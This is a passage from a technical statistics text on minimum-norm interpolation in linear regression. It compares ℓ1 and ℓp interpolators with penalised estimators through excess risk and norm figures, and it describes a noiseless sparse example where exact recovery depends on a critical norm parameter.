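| 1 ≤ p < 2 | Gaussian β*, no sparsity | rises |

In the running example with ten nonzero coefficients and n = 250, the ℓ1 interpolator has an ℓ1 norm of 24.0 and an excess risk of 1.7. With the best penalty, the same equations give an ℓ1 norm of 10.1 and an excess risk of 0.26. Most of the interpolator's extra norm comes from fitting noise.

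The results of Donhauser and colleagues suggest why the intermediate norms behave differently. When most of the error comes from shrinking the true coefficients, a penalty adds to that error, and the noise is spread too thinly to matter much. As the penalty weakens, the norm grows and the risk falls. Kur and colleagues prove that, for sparse enough problems and p strictly between 1 and 2, the gain from fitting the data exactly grows as p gets smaller and as β* gets sparser.

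Their most extreme example has no noise, many more features than examples, and about n/(2 log(d/n)) true coefficients equal to ±1. To compute the minimised norm of a vector, split it into two parts and add the ℓ1 norm of one to a multiple of the largest absolute entry of the other. The norm is the smallest total over all such splits. If the multiple is above a critical value, the solution recovers β* exactly. Just below that value, a dense vector with entries of roughly equal size fits the labels with a smaller norm than β*, and the solution predicts no better than β̂ = 0. In the limit of large n and d, the training error is zero in both cases.
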